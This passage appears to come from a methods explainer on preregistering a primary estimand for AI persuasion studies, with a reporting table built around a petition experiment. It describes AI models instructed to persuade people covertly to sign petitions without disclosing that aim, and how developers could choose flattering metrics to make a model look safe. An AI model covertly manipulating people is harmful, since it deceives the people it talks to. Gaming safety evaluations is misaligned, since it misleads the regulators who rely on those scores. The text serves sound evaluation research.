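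The choice of summary measure also changes the comparison. The open conversation was about 11 times as effective as the covert persuasion in standard deviations, and about 21 times as effective in percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Chance and rounding could explain some of this gap because the covert effect was only 1 point, which is a reason to report both effects and not just their ratio.

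### Choosing one primary estimand

Asking for more quantities gives researchers more chances to report whichever one looks best. Five quantities, three outcomes and two points in time make 30 possible results. Even if the AI had no effect, at least one could easily look significant by chance.

The solution is to *preregister* one primary estimand, which means publishing it before collecting the data. Researchers can then report everything else as secondary, including unfavorable results. If they change the primary estimand, they should say when and why. Drug trials already work this way. GMP News' *ICH E9 Addendum adopted* explains that a change to the estimand is recorded as an amendment to the trial's protocol, and that reports should give the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group.

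It also helps to distinguish sensitivity analyses from analyses of a different estimand. The FDA guideline uses the term *sensitivity analysis* only for analyses that keep the same estimand and change the assumptions. The worst-case calculation for people who dropped out of the petition experiment is an example. Measuring donations instead of signatures changes the estimand, so a reassuring result for donations can't confirm the result for signatures.

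Preregistration still leaves room for exploration. In the first petition experiment, the researchers had planned to estimate only the average effects, and they found the weak link between opinions and signatures while exploring the data. They preregistered that analysis for the second experiment and got a similar result, which makes the finding more credible.

Preregistration doesn't stop a developer from choosing a flattering estimand in advance. A developer that wants its model to look safe could openly preregister the average effect on strongly held opinions, count refusals as failures to persuade, measure the outcome a month later, and report the results accurately. When a score will decide whether a model can be released, the regulator or an independent evaluator should set the primary estimand, and the developer should publish results for each conversation so that others can calculate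 other estimands.

The last column of this table fills in the details for the second petition experiment:

| Part | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Who took part, and whom the result is meant to describe | UK adults from an online panel |
| Items | How many, how the researchers chose them, and whether the result should extend to others | Eight real petitions, some on high-profile issues |
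| Persuader | Model, instructions, and what persuadees know about them | Four AI models, told to get a signature without revealing that aim |
| Comparison | What the other group does | Neutral chat with an AI |
| Exposure | Share of invited people who talk, and for how long | Paid participants, 2 to 10 turns |
| Outcome and time | What counts as success, and when | A submitted signature, straight after the chat |
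| Refusals and dropout | The rule, and the number in each group | Analysis leaves out 301 people who quit and 66 who failed an attention check |
| Summary measure | Average, share past a threshold, or chance over several attempts, with its uncertainty | Difference in the share who signed: 19.7 points |
| Variation | How much the effect differs between items and, with repeated conversations, between people | Main model has one average effect for all petitions |
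| Status | Primary or secondary, and any changes to the plan | Signing was the primary behavioural outcome |
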